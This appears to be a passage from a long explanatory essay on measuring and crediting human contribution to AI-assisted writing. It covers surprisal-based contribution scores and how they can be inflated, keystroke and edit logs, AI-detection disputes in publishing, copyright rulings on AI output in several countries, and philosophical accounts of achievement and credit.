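Here x is the person's input and y is the text. I(y) is the text's surprisal under the model without the prompt, and I(y|x) is its surprisal with the prompt. If a text has a surprisal of 100 nats without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 1 − 40/100, or 0.6. The prompt accounts for 60 per cent of the surprisal, and the other 40 per cent comes from the model's random draws while generating the text. A text that merely repeated the prompt would score close to 1.

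### What the score gets right

To test the score, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts, and patent abstracts. They then had models produce new versions from the whole text, which the model polished, a summary of it, only its title, or only its subject in a few words. The scores fell in that order, even when one model wrote the text and another calculated the surprisal. This matters because users of commercial chatbots often can't see the model's probabilities.

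*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026), a critique of the score from October, repeated the test on 30 news articles with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and found the same order. The average score was 0.85 for polishing, 0.71 for a summary, 0.54 for a title and 0.49 for a subject.

The score also agreed with human judgement. Three annotators compared 1,500 pairs of prompts and outputs and chose the one with more human contribution, and their majority choice matched the score's ranking 96 per cent of the time. However, Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and their instructions defined human contribution as the share of the text's information that the person supplied. The agreement therefore shows that the formula fits this definition, but not that the definition matches what people normally mean by contribution.

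Xie and colleagues also scored real ChatGPT conversations. In their two published examples, a request to edit or rewrite a text scored 93 per cent and a request for help with creative writing scored 16 per cent. The difference makes sense because someone who asks for an edit has to supply the text.

But the percentages are hard to take literally. In the repeat test, a subject of about four words received nearly half the credit for a whole news article. Abstracts that the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote from only a title averaged 0.79. Some of this credit probably belongs to the rest of the prompt, because asking for a news article of a certain length makes any news article less surprising. The score is therefore more useful for ranking texts by the same model than for stating how much of one text came from the person.

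The score also does not measure effort. Someone who spent a week on a prompt would get the same score as someone who typed the same words in a minute. When Xie and colleagues raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, the scores fell although the person's input stayed the same. The scores also fell when they asked for a longer article from the same title.

*Value Over Language Model* (2026) proposes instead measuring how much content the writer added to what a model could already produce unprompted. This is closer to a measure of whether the person was needed. A student who works out a standard argument alone would presumably score low, however long the work took, because a model would have produced the same argument.

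### Selection in bits

Surprisal can also measure choosing among drafts on the same scale as prompting. A text of 1,000 words has about 1,300 tokens, and Amin and colleagues put fluent model-written prose at about 1 nat per token, so the text has about 1,300 nats, or roughly 1,900 bits. Choosing one of ten drafts adds at most 3.3 bits, less than 0.2% of the total. To determine the whole text by selection alone, a person would have to choose from at least 10⁵⁰⁰ drafts.

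But most of those 1,900 bits are trivial, such as whether the model wrote "big" or "large", or began a sentence with "However". The 3.3 bits might include the choice of a good argument over a bad one. Comparing the two numbers shows how little of the wording a curator decides, but not how much the decision mattered. The score for prompts has the same problem.

### Eight meaningless codes

Amin and colleagues tried to raise the score without contributing anything. They gave models a title and asked for a news article that included, word for word, eight random details unrelated to the story, such as the code "PX-7A9-A11" or the measurement "244.6 ms". Across seven models and 300 titles, these articles scored 13 to 27 points higher (out of 100) than articles written from the title alone. With Llama, articles written from a title and eight codes scored higher than those written from a summary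 of the article's key ideas.

Xie and colleagues had tried to manipulate their own score by telling the model to use words it rarely uses, or to imitate human writing. Neither instruction made much difference, because neither helps to predict any particular word. But if the prompt contains a code such as "PX-7A9-A11", the model can predict with near certainty a string that it would otherwise have almost no chance of guessing.

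The score also depends on which prompt the evaluator has. Amin and colleagues took the articles that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had written with the codes and scored each one twice. The articles averaged 85 per cent human when the evaluator had the full prompt, but 15 per cent when it had only the request with the title, because the codes then counted as surprising text that the person had not supplied. A company that logs everything sent to its model and a teacher who sees only what a student typed could reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

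The reason is that the score of a text is a weighted average of the scores of its parts, and the weight of each part is its share of the total unprompted surprisal. Suppose the body of an article carries 400 nats and scores 0.40, and a line of codes at the end carries 100 nats and scores 0.95. The codes have a fifth of the surprisal and therefore a fifth of the weight:

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

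Adding one line of codes raised the score by 11 points. The increase would have been smaller if the body had scored higher, and indeed adding codes to articles that Llama had polished from a complete human draft did not raise their scores.

The weights don't depend on length or importance. Suppose a consultant's report will recommend either closing an office or keeping it open, and the model assigns the two equal probability. A client whose prompt specifies which to recommend supplies one bit, because once the word "close" appears in the report, the model can predict much of what follows without the prompt. A seven-digit telephone number in the same prompt supplies about 23 bits.

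Amin and colleagues accept that the codes are information the person supplied, but they see this as the problem, because text that is hard to guess and easy to copy scores highest. They also accept that a code might be the essential content of a laboratory protocol. A stronger objection is that the trick is crude. An editor would notice random codes in a news story, and a subtler version, requiring two rare words, raised the score by only about three points, no more than common words did. But names, figures and quotations have the same effect as codes, so the score can mislead even when nobody is cheating. A program that ignored all such strings would also ignore the real measurements in a scientist's prompt.

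Xie and colleagues also offer a version of the score for texts whose prompt is unknown. It estimates the least a person must have contributed by assuming that a plausible prompt would leave each token with a small fixed amount of surprisal. Rare text directly raises this estimate. Adding eight codes to Llama's articles raised it from 0.36 to 0.68, with no prompt involved.

### Who wrote the prompt

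A better formula might give less weight to codes, but it still wouldn't show who wrote the prompt. Suppose one person works out an argument, types it up and asks a model to polish it. Another person gets the same argument from a model, pastes it into a new conversation and makes the same request. Anyone who sees only the request to polish has the same evidence in both cases. If the first person contributed 0.8 of the text and the second nothing, the safest estimate is 0.4, which is wrong by 0.4 in both cases. Amin and colleagues prove that, in general, any method limited to the prompt and the text must in the worst case be wrong by at least half the contribution in question.

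This limits what anyone can certify about a single text. Estimates could still be accurate on average, for instance in a class where the teacher knows that nearly all the students write their own prompts. But the problem also arises without deception. In a conversation like Parrott's, the model's questions and outlines are part of the context for the final draft, and someone has to decide which of them count as the person's input. The same decision has to be made about templates and about passages that a search tool adds to the prompt.

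Amin and colleagues conclude that reliable claims about a person's contribution to a text require a record of how it was made, such as a revision history or keystroke log.

### Counting words and edits

Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, collected such records from 77 American college students. Each wrote an essay about automation in an editor with ChatGPT alongside, running GPT-3.5 Turbo. The software logged every keystroke, every conversation and everything the students pasted. Jelson and colleagues calculated two ratios from the logs:

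Human Contribution Ratio = typed words that remain ÷ all words in the final essay

Human Edit Ratio = (words typed + words deleted) ÷ (words typed + words deleted + words pasted from ChatGPT)

The Human Edit Ratio corrects for a weakness of the Human Contribution Ratio. Suppose a student types a 300-word essay, asks ChatGPT to improve it, deletes the original and pastes in a new version of 320 words. The Human Contribution Ratio is 0 because no typed words remain, although the student may have supplied every idea. The Human Edit Ratio counts the 300 words typed and the 300 deleted, out of 920 words typed, deleted or pasted, which gives 0.65.

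On the basis of these ratios, an algorithm sorted the students into four groups, which Jelson and colleagues named.

| Group | Students | Human Contribution Ratio | Human Edit Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead Authors | 37 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Collaborators | 15 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Drafters | 11 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Vibe Writers | 14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Drafters and Vibe Writers both handed in essays that were almost entirely pasted text. But many Drafters had first written a draft of their own, and as a group they took significantly longer. A teacher who saw only the finished essays would miss that difference in effort.

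Neither ratio counts ideas that a writer takes from ChatGPT without pasting its text. One Lead Author had ChatGPT write a complete essay, used it as a reference and then typed a different one. Another took ideas from ChatGPT's answer before writing alone. Conversely, one Collaborator started from ChatGPT's draft, adopted the position it chose and made only small changes to suit their own style. Jelson and colleagues, two of whom reviewed this case as writing instructors, describe ChatGPT as the primary author.

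Like HTER, the Human Edit Ratio leaves out thinking that involves no typing, and it is as easy to inflate as the surprisal score. A student who pasted the same 320-word essay, then typed and deleted 300 words of nonsense, would also get 0.65.

Buck and colleagues counted sentences instead of words in their study of the climate scientists' report. They measured how many of the AI draft's sentences had a counterpart in the final version (Retention) and how many of the final sentences had no counterpart in the draft (Intervention). The AI's content largely survived, and the experts also added a great deal, which made the report longer. However, matching sentences by theme can hide short but important corrections. For example, the sentence in which the scientists changed "medium" confidence to "low" presumably still counted as retained.

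### The rhythm of typing

Keystroke timing can help show whether a person composed a text or copied it, which a word count cannot. People who compose as they type tend to slow down where the content is complex, while people who copy type more evenly. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, reports a correlation of 0.35 to 0.55 between complexity and the gaps between keystrokes for composition, and below 0.15 for copying. In a test on 4,971 writers, a statistical model using seven features of their typing achieved an AUC of 0.83, so given one composed text and one copied text, it would pick out the composed one 83 per cent of the time. Typing patterns are therefore informative, but the model would get about one pair in six wrong, which is far too high an error rate to justify accusing anyone.

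Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, looked for pasted text rather than text copied by hand. They analysed 1,447 recorded sessions in which people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3, and simulated another 400 in which someone pastes nearly the whole document and lightly edits it. Their program identified the simulated sessions almost perfectly and wrongly flagged only one of the real ones. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from the design, because they defined the simulated behaviour by its large pastes. The program was much worse at telling people who had accepted several suggestions from people who had accepted few or none.

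So timing can reveal wholesale pasting but is little use for detecting ordinary AI help. In the real sessions, 93 per cent of the characters from GPT-3 stayed in the final text, and people deleted a smaller share of them than of those they typed themselves. Someone could take much of an essay from the model a sentence at a time, and the log would look like normal writing.

An innocent writer who dictates, or who drafts in another program and pastes the result, produces the same sudden jump in length in the log as someone who pastes from a chatbot. Davalos and Zhang therefore argue that a flag should lead to a conversation and never be used as proof of cheating.

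Several companies now sell authors software that records their typing and revisions, in some cases with cryptographic timestamps, but these records can easily make AI text look like a person's own. According to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired article, Max Spero of the detection company Pangram points out that a user can retype AI text by hand or have a program type it. Retyping a 1,000-word essay at 40 words a minute takes 25 minutes of work, but the typist makes no decisions about the text.

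### Eleven drafts

In November 2026 the literary agent Sara O'Keefe dropped the debut novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens over suspected AI use in the love story *Wild Horse Country*. O'Connor Mertens denies the allegation. She says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the novel herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

O'Keefe, the agent, had seen some of this evidence. O'Keefe's letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reproduced on Substack, describes eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. O'Keefe had also run portions of the novel through two AI detectors, and both rated them as human-written. Then a British publisher reported that a third program, Pangram Pro, indicated AI generation, and O'Keefe suspended every deal for the book that day.

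Many writers were outraged that a detection score had outweighed the author's drafts. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, doesn't claim to know what happened but thinks such documents can't settle who wrote the text. A stuck writer can give Claude notes and drafts and ask it to repair a plot hole in chapter four, find a better ending or fix the pacing throughout. This works better the more material the writer has. Someone with eleven drafts and a full notebook may have written every word, or may have been unusually well equipped to get good prose from a model.

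This is the same problem as with the machine-written prompt, but with a much richer record. Friedman's "little to nothing" still seems too strong. Dated drafts can show that the characters and plot existed early on, and comparing a passage across versions can show whether it developed gradually or appeared all at once. Drafts are therefore reasonable evidence of where a story came from and how much work went into it. They are much weaker evidence of who worded the final version, which is what the publisher doubted. A model can also produce "earlier" drafts of a finished book on request.

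Drafts can even count against a writer. Friedman reports that Thélyson Orélien's Canadian publisher dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in early versions of his novel, which was on the longlist for France's Prix Goncourt.

### Information, labour and authorship

The measures give different results because they measure different things. Suppose four people each end up with a 1,000-word article. The scores in the table are Amin and colleagues' averages for Llama's much shorter news articles, so they are only a rough guide. The times again assume speeds of 18 words a minute for writing, 240 for reading and 40 for retyping.

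| What the person does | Time | Human-contribution score | Human Contribution Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an article, has a model polish it and pastes in the result | About an hour | 0.85 | 0 |
| Gives a model a title and eight random codes to copy, and pastes in the result | A minute or two | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gives a model a title, reads 100 drafts and pastes in the best | 7 hours | 0.55 | 0 |
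| Gives a model a title and retypes its article by hand | 25 minutes | 0.55 | 1 |

The person who read 100 drafts worked by far the longest. The score leaves out that work because it covers only the prompt, but counting the choice of draft would add only 6.6 bits out of roughly 1,900. The person who retyped the article has a perfect Human Contribution Ratio, although they decided none of the words after the title.

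None of these columns measures authorship, which is a status that law or custom gives someone for making a work. Most people would probably call the first person an author and hesitate over the other three, but no column alone justifies that judgement. That judgement depends on what the person decided and how much those decisions mattered to the article. Xie and colleagues warn against equating a share of the information with creativity or authorship. Labour shouldn't be equated with authorship either, so a defender who can document seven hours of work, or a score of 0.75, still has to explain why that should make anyone the author.

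## Copyright: why hard work is not enough

Courts and registration offices must settle the question of authorship because they have to decide who owns a text. Copyright gives an author exclusive rights in a work, above all the right to copy and distribute it. In the United States, spending seven hours reading a hundred drafts does not help someone qualify for those rights.

### The telephone directory

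In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Tel. Service Co.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which lower courts had often protected collections of facts to reward the labour of gathering them. Rural Telephone Service, a small phone company in Kansas, had published a directory that listed its customers alphabetically. Feist Publications copied some of the listings without permission for a directory covering a wider area. The Court held that nobody can own a fact and that listing names alphabetically is not creative. Rural therefore lost, regardless of how much work its directory had taken.

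US copyright law requires originality, which means that the author created the work independently and with at least a little creativity. A limerick made up in two minutes meets that standard, and time spent doesn't count towards it, so proving that an AI novel took as many hours as an ordinary one would bring someone no closer to owning it. Premise 2 of the defender's argument, that prompting, selecting and editing take as much work as writing, is therefore irrelevant to US copyright even where it is true.

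The kind of work matters because copyright covers only expression, such as the wording of a text, and not the facts or ideas it conveys. Much of the work Schnell listed in defence of his column, such as developing the ideas and weighing the evidence, falls outside copyright. His decisions about the structure and final wording are more likely to be protected.

### Prompts and control

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) is the fullest official account of how these rules apply to AI. Copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work, but American owners generally need to apply to the Office for registration before they can sue.

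The Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. It relied on cases about commissioned work. Conceiving a sculpture and giving the sculptor detailed suggestions did not make a nonprofit group an author of the work. But a man who told a printer exactly how to combine a set of maps could be the author of the result, because the printer only carried out his instructions. Whoever gives the instructions is the author if the remaining work is "rote or mechanical transcription". By this test, someone who dictates a letter to transcription software is its author, but someone who asks a model for a letter of complaint is not.

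To show that prompting isn't like dictation, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also contained a long list of photographic terms. The image included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" that the Office had requested. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, or the human hand that held the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, Gemini produced a very different cat.

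In comments to the Office, the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a user should count as the author of an output if their instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect their own original conception. The Office replied that even highly detailed prompts don't control how the system turns them into an output. A user can still own the prompt itself if it is creative enough, so many of the people who wrote 150-word plots for Joshi and Vogel probably owned those plots, even if they didn't own the resulting stories.

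The Office says that revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't give the user copyright in the output either. The effort is irrelevant under *Feist*, and each new attempt only "re-rolls" the dice, producing more outputs to choose from.

That is a poor description of how people revise text with a language model. When Parrott told Claude to break up a section and move its anecdote elsewhere, the draft was still in the conversation, and the instruction changed one feature of it. The Office accepts that editing tools can give users control over individual elements of an output, and it mentions ChatGPT's canvas, where a user can highlight a passage and write instructions for a particular change. Such an instruction is also a prompt, so the line between prompting and editing is less clear than the report's separate headings suggest. *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), a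 post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, makes a similar objection, that selecting, editing and adapting can't be separated from iterative prompting.

The Office allowed that its view might change. Prompts might be enough for copyright if future systems let users control the expression closely enough, but users might have even less control if systems increasingly rewrite their prompts before acting on them. The Office also noted that a system whose contribution was merely mechanical would raise questions about how useful AI was to the creative process. Chiang made a similar point about his imaginary novel-writing program.

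### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

The main court test of these ideas concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image Jason Allen made mostly with the image generator Midjourney. It won an art competition at a state fair in 2022. The application to register it did not mention AI, but the Office learned from news coverage that AI had been used and asked for details.

Allen said he entered prompts at least 624 times. Each attempt gave him four images, so he had about 2,500 to choose from, and Midjourney then made four variations on the one he picked. Choosing among all these images conveys at most as much information as answering about 13 yes-or-no questions. Allen refused to disclose his prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick, and described only their general subjects, such as the type of scene, tone, colours and composition. It is therefore unknown how much the prompts determined.

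Allen also retouched the image in Photoshop. The Office was willing to register those changes if he disclaimed the machine-made image underneath, but he insisted on registering the whole picture. He sued after the Office refused three times. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. In the brief's example for text, someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare will get one, but the software determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

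The government has strong support for its position that effort alone isn't enough. The appeals court whose rulings bind the judge in Allen's case held in 2008 that even skilled and creative labour doesn't guarantee copyright in the product. The number of attempts is also ambiguous evidence of control. Allen presents his 624 attempts as the gradual refinement of an idea, while the government argues that he couldn't determine what Midjourney produced and had to keep trying until he liked something. The prompts themselves would help to show which side is right.

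A victory for the government might not mean much for people who use current language models. The government's brief states that the case doesn't concern image models released since early 2025, which can revise a picture in response to plain English. Allen could only accept or reject each image as a whole in the version of Midjourney he used, and nothing in the record indicates that the first 623 prompts affected how it processed the 624th. The court is also judging the Office's decision by the evidence the Office had, which doesn't include the prompts. As of June 2026, Law360's case page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, listed no ruling.

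In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an appeals court in Washington held that an author must be a human being. Stephen Thaler had named his "Creativity Machine" as the author of an image and said that the machine worked autonomously, so the court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute to an AI image to be its author.

### Cameras and chance

Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. In 1884, the Supreme Court faced the objection that photographs are the work of a machine, in a case about Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde. It upheld the copyright because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and evoked the expression he wanted. The camera recorded his decisions about what the viewer would see.

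The comparison is harder to dismiss when the photographer controls less. A wildlife photographer may leave a camera by a path and get a picture of a leopard that no one posed. The U.S. Copyright Office says the copyright in such a picture rests mainly on the angle, location, speed and exposure that the photographer set. It gives a similar answer about Jackson Pollock, who couldn't predict where each drop of paint would land but chose the colours, number of layers and placement of each addition, and made the movements himself. In its view, copyright depends on how much the person controls, not on whether they can predict the result.

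This explains why unpredictability alone doesn't disqualify AI users, but it doesn't show that they control less than every photographer. A person who gives a model a scene-by-scene outline, a narrator and a page of style rules has probably made more decisions that affect the result than someone taking a holiday snapshot, who makes a few choices in a few seconds. The government points out in its brief that photographers don't own everything in their pictures either. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), the photographer could not claim a father's pose with his daughter on his shoulders, their clothes or the church behind them. But Harney had a copyright in the photograph, which he could have used against anyone who reprinted it, while the writer of the outline has no such right in the finished story as a whole.

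The better reason for treating photographs and prompted text differently is that a camera adds no expression of its own. It records whatever was there when the photographer makes no decision, whereas a model fills in what a prompt leaves out with its own wording, which in a story is most of what copyright protects. This argument is strong against short prompts but weakens as the instructions become more specific, which suggests that protection should depend on how specific the prompt is rather than on a general rule about prompts.

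Writers who use chance are a harder case for the Office. A poet who cuts up a newspaper, draws the words from a bag and copies them out in that order has made the poem by hand but chosen almost none of its wording. The Office's account of Pollock, who made a choice with every movement, doesn't fit this poet very well. If the Office applied its test consistently, the poet would get little or no copyright, and the physical work of cutting and copying shouldn't change that.

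### Choosing and arranging

Some of the Office's commenters defended a theory called authorship by adoption, in which a person becomes the author of an unplanned result by deciding to keep it. The theory goes back to a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings, in which the judge speculated that bad eyesight or a clap of thunder might make a copyist's hand slip, and that the copyist could then adopt the variation as their own. But that copyist was already making the engraving, while someone who picks an AI draft had no part in wording it. The law professor Daniel Gervais compares the person picking a draft to a gallery customer who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one.

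The U.S. Copyright Office does not consider selecting a single output to be authorship. Selecting and arranging many pieces can be authorship if it involves some creativity, though two or three pieces are generally too few. *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, gives the example of an anthologist, who can own the order of the stories without owning the stories. Someone who takes thirty passages from eight drafts and puts them in their own order may likewise own the arrangement, but they would own nothing in the best draft if they simply kept it.

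The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) cites a precedent involving a book whose words its publishers attributed to spiritual beings. A federal appeals court held that copyright could cover only the human selection and arrangement of the revelations.

*Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova with images from Midjourney, was the first well-known AI case of this type. In February 2023 the US Copyright Office decided that Kashtanova held copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not in the pictures themselves. Later registrations for works containing AI material have likewise covered only the human contribution. The Office reported hundreds of these registrations in January 2025 and thousands a year later.

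Elisa Shupe's registration comes closest to prose. Shupe, a retired US Army veteran, wrote the novel *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words* with extensive help from ChatGPT and applied to register it in October 2023. The Office refused. According to Hogan Lovells' *Windows into the future*, her appeal described long hours of work, tailored prompts and changes to nearly every sentence. The Decoder's *US Copyright Office grants partial copyright for book written with ChatGPT's help* reports that she also argued she could finish the book only with ChatGPT because of disabilities, including cognitive impairments, and compared ChatGPT to an amputee's prosthesis.

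In April 2024 the Office registered Shupe's "selection, coordination, and arrangement of text generated by artificial intelligence". Jane Friedman explains that nobody may copy the book without permission, but its individual sentences and paragraphs aren't protected. If Shupe rewrote most of the sentences, this seems too narrow. Nine months later, the Office confirmed in a report that a person can own creative changes to AI text as well as its arrangement. Whether Shupe deserved more depends on how ChatGPT's sentences compare with hers, because small changes to every sentence could still leave the machine's expression largely intact. No court has tested the registration, so it's unclear what Shupe could enforce.

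### The person's own words in the output

People have a stronger claim when they give the model something they wrote and the result still contains it. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates this with another work by Kashtanova, *Rose Enigma*. Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses growing out of it and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic image. The outline, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems were still visible, so the Office registered those elements but excluded the lighting and three-dimensional modelling that the system had added.

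In a second case, the applicant had an AI program redraw his photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, partly because the original photograph wasn't clearly visible in it. Both applicants had started with a picture they made themselves, so the difference was how much of that picture remained in the final image.

For prose, the Office gives the example of an author who has a model change a story from the first person to the third. Most of the author's expression would survive, and the author would keep the copyright in it. The same should be true of someone who writes an article, asks a model to polish it and pastes in the whole result. In these cases the law is closer to Xie and colleagues' surprisal score than to a count of typed words, except that copyright doesn't cover facts or random codes.

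Using a model only to brainstorm or make a preliminary outline doesn't affect the copyright in what the person then writes. McArdle says that AI never drafts her columns, so these rules don't threaten her copyright in them.

### Where attempts and prompts count for more

In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite conclusion from the Copyright Office. It held that a user who made a picture with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, was the picture's author. He had selected over 150 prompts and then made adjustments, which the court regarded as "intellectual achievements" that reflected his personal expression. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

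Chinese courts have also ruled against users. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect Midjourney images of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim to an AI picture of a cat pendant because the user could not produce the original records of the process, only a later reconstruction. Chinese judges can treat prompting as creative, but they expect users to prove what they did. By that standard, Allen's refusal to disclose the prompts would be a serious problem for his claim.

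Japan's official guidance lists four factors to consider: the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs, and any later human changes. Under the guidance, a large number of attempts doesn't count by itself, but it can count when the user keeps checking the output and correcting the instructions.

A Japanese criminal case could test this. In November 2025, police in Chiba referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors for allegedly using someone else's AI images as book covers, according to the OECD's *First Copyright Violation Case Involving AI-Generated Images in Japan* (2025). Automaton's *Japan's legal experts think AI-generated images can qualify as copyrighted works* reports that the man who made one of the images told police he had given Stable Diffusion more than 20,000 prompts, including detailed instructions and revisions. At ten seconds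 each, those prompts would take about 56 hours.

The police accepted that he owned a copyright, but police don't decide who owns one. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that no Japanese court has yet found AI output copyrightable. Under Japan's criteria, a court would need to know what those prompts changed as well as how many there were.

British law can give rights to a user who made very little effort. Since 1988, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act has covered works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and protects the work for fifty years. With generative AI, that will usually be the person who typed the prompt, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. If so, even a three-word prompt might qualify.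 But Parliament passed the provision long before generative AI existed, and its fit with the general requirement of originality is unclear.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) proposes abolishing protection for wholly computer-generated works and keeping it for works that people create with AI's help. SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* reports that ministers found minimal evidence that anyone actively uses the provision for wholly computer-generated works. According to Artquest's *Copyright and AI progress*, they have put off removing it while they monitor its use, so it remains in force for now.

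### What the editor of a machine's draft owns

Suppose an American columnist asks a model for a ten-paragraph column. She completely rewrites four paragraphs, moves two others and checks every fact in the six she keeps. She owns the four paragraphs she wrote, and she may also own the arrangement of the whole column if her ordering was creative enough, but she doesn't own the wording of the other six. A website that reprinted the whole column would infringe her copyright, but one that took only two of the untouched paragraphs probably would not.

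The hours she spent checking do not give her any copyright. If she searched an archive all afternoon and changed one date, the new date is a fact, and nobody can own it. In the *Zarya* decision, the Office found that Kashtanova's retouching of a character's mouth was too minor to protect. The same may be true of the work of post-editors who change eight words in a hundred, or who mostly swap one phrase for another. No set percentage of changes makes an edited text the editor's. The Office decides case by case whether the changes are original, and if they are, the editor gains copyright only in those changes.

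Nobody else owns the unedited AI sentences either. A client can own a ghostwriter's book because the ghostwriter is a human author who can sign over the rights. The AI sentences have no human author, so there is no copyright for the model's maker to transfer.

To register the column, the columnist has to disclose that it contains more than a trivial amount of AI text and briefly describe her own contribution. If she later sues someone who copied part of it, she may have to show which sentences are hers. A saved copy of the model's draft would be the simplest evidence, but it would also help the defendant identify which sentences he was free to copy.

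In the earlier example of a personal essay, the writer who replaced 40 of the model's 50 sentences would own those 40, possibly the arrangement, and whatever remained of the memories they had typed into the prompt. If they had written the essay without the model, they would have finished 18 minutes sooner and owned all 50 sentences.

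## Who gets credit for AI-assisted writing

Copyright does not depend on hours worked, but people often praise effort. A teacher may give a weak essay a few marks for effort, and spectators applaud the last runner in a marathon. The case for credit therefore looks easier to make than the case for legal ownership. If prompting a model and selecting and editing its text is as hard as writing, the person who does it seems to deserve as much praise as a writer.

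### Difficulty and competence

The philosopher Gwen Bradford treats hard work as central to achievement in her book *Achievement* (2015). In her account, an achievement has a process and a product, such as a climb and the climber's arrival at the summit. The process must be difficult, meaning that it requires enough effort. The person must also competently cause the product, which means, roughly, that they understand how their actions bring about the result. The product doesn't have to be useful, so reaching a summit is an achievement if the climb was hard and the climber knew what they were doing, even if nobody benefits.

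Parrott's essays seem to pass both tests, because her process takes a lot of effort and she knows what each phase is for. Someone who regenerates a draft forty times and keeps the last one, without being able to say why it is better, has also put in effort, but the result owes more to luck. A competent coach could get another good essay on a new subject and predict which instructions would help. Allen and the US government are arguing about roughly this kind of competence when they dispute whether his 624 attempts were refinement or repeated luck.

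Some people who coach a model to write do achieve something, but it may not be what a writer achieves. Flying a helicopter to a mountain top in a storm can take more skill than walking up on a fine day. Both the pilot and the walker reach the summit, but the pilot deserves credit only for the flight, not for a climb. Likewise, a coach may deserve credit for getting a good essay out of a model, but not for writing it.

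These two kinds of credit can apply to different parts of one text. Suppose a reader admires an essay about a closed mill for its argument that the town declined because the young people left, and for its comparison of the empty site to a pulled tooth. If the coach worked out the argument and the model supplied the comparison, the coach deserves praise for thinking of the argument but only for recognising that the comparison was good, however many hours the coach put in. A byline doesn't show this difference, and many readers will assume the coach thought of both.

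Some labour contributes nothing to the text, such as moving Joshi and Vogel's slider or retyping a model's essay by hand. Someone who retypes an essay competently can be praised only for the typing.

Unnecessary effort can still count, though. The philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Climbers do this when they climb a mountain that has a cable car, because climbing is what they want to do. Similarly, someone who writes an essay that a model could have written just as well has achieved no less because the model exists. But most people who coach a model presumably want the essay rather than the experience of coaching, so extra hours are a drawback for them.

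Basing credit on effort would also mean giving fluent writers less of it. Yglesias writes quickly, so a good column may take him less effort than it takes a coach, but few readers would give him less credit for it. One answer is that his fluency took years of practice, but coaches can say the same, since Hart worked in publishing for many years before she built her system. The question is then what the practice made each of them good at.

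Coaching also gets easier as models improve. An essay that took forty prompts in 2023 might take two now, so by Bradford's standard the earlier coach achieved more, even if the two essays are identical. That is defensible, since flying alone across the Atlantic was also a greater achievement in 1927 than it is today. But it means part of a coach's credit comes from the weakness of the tool, so the credit shrinks as the tool improves.

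### Clients, directors and editors

People had customs for crediting shared work long before language models, and these are rarely based on hours worked. The tennis player Andre Agassi's memoir *Open* (2009) has only his name on the cover, although the journalist J. R. Moehringer worked on it with him. Agassi says in the acknowledgements that he asked Moehringer many times to put his name on the book, but Moehringer thought only one name belonged there. Readers who know this tend to credit Agassi with the life story and the candour, and Moehringer with the prose.

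Someone who spends many evenings telling a model their memories, and publishes the text it writes from them, has a claim to credit like Agassi's. They may have done a lot of work, but their claim covers the book's content and not how it is told. A client who gives a ghostwriter only a famous name and a fee has a much weaker claim, as does someone who gives a model only a title.

By custom, credit for writing a political speech is almost completely separate from responsibility for its content. Few people expect a president to have drafted an address, but everyone holds the president to its promises. Similarly, Druckenmiller's defence of his opinion piece, that it carried his name and his message, shows that he stands behind it but gives no reason to praise him for its sentences.

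Bennett Miller compared himself to a film director. Directors get more credit than a ghostwriter's client because they shape how a film looks and sounds as well as what it is about. They get this credit without acting, lighting or composing, and an animator may spend more hours on a film than its director. But a film also credits many other people, and most of the praise for a superb performance goes to the actor. An essay usually names one author, so a coach who wants only a director's credit has to add a note saying who did what. Parrott went further and published an essay about her method.

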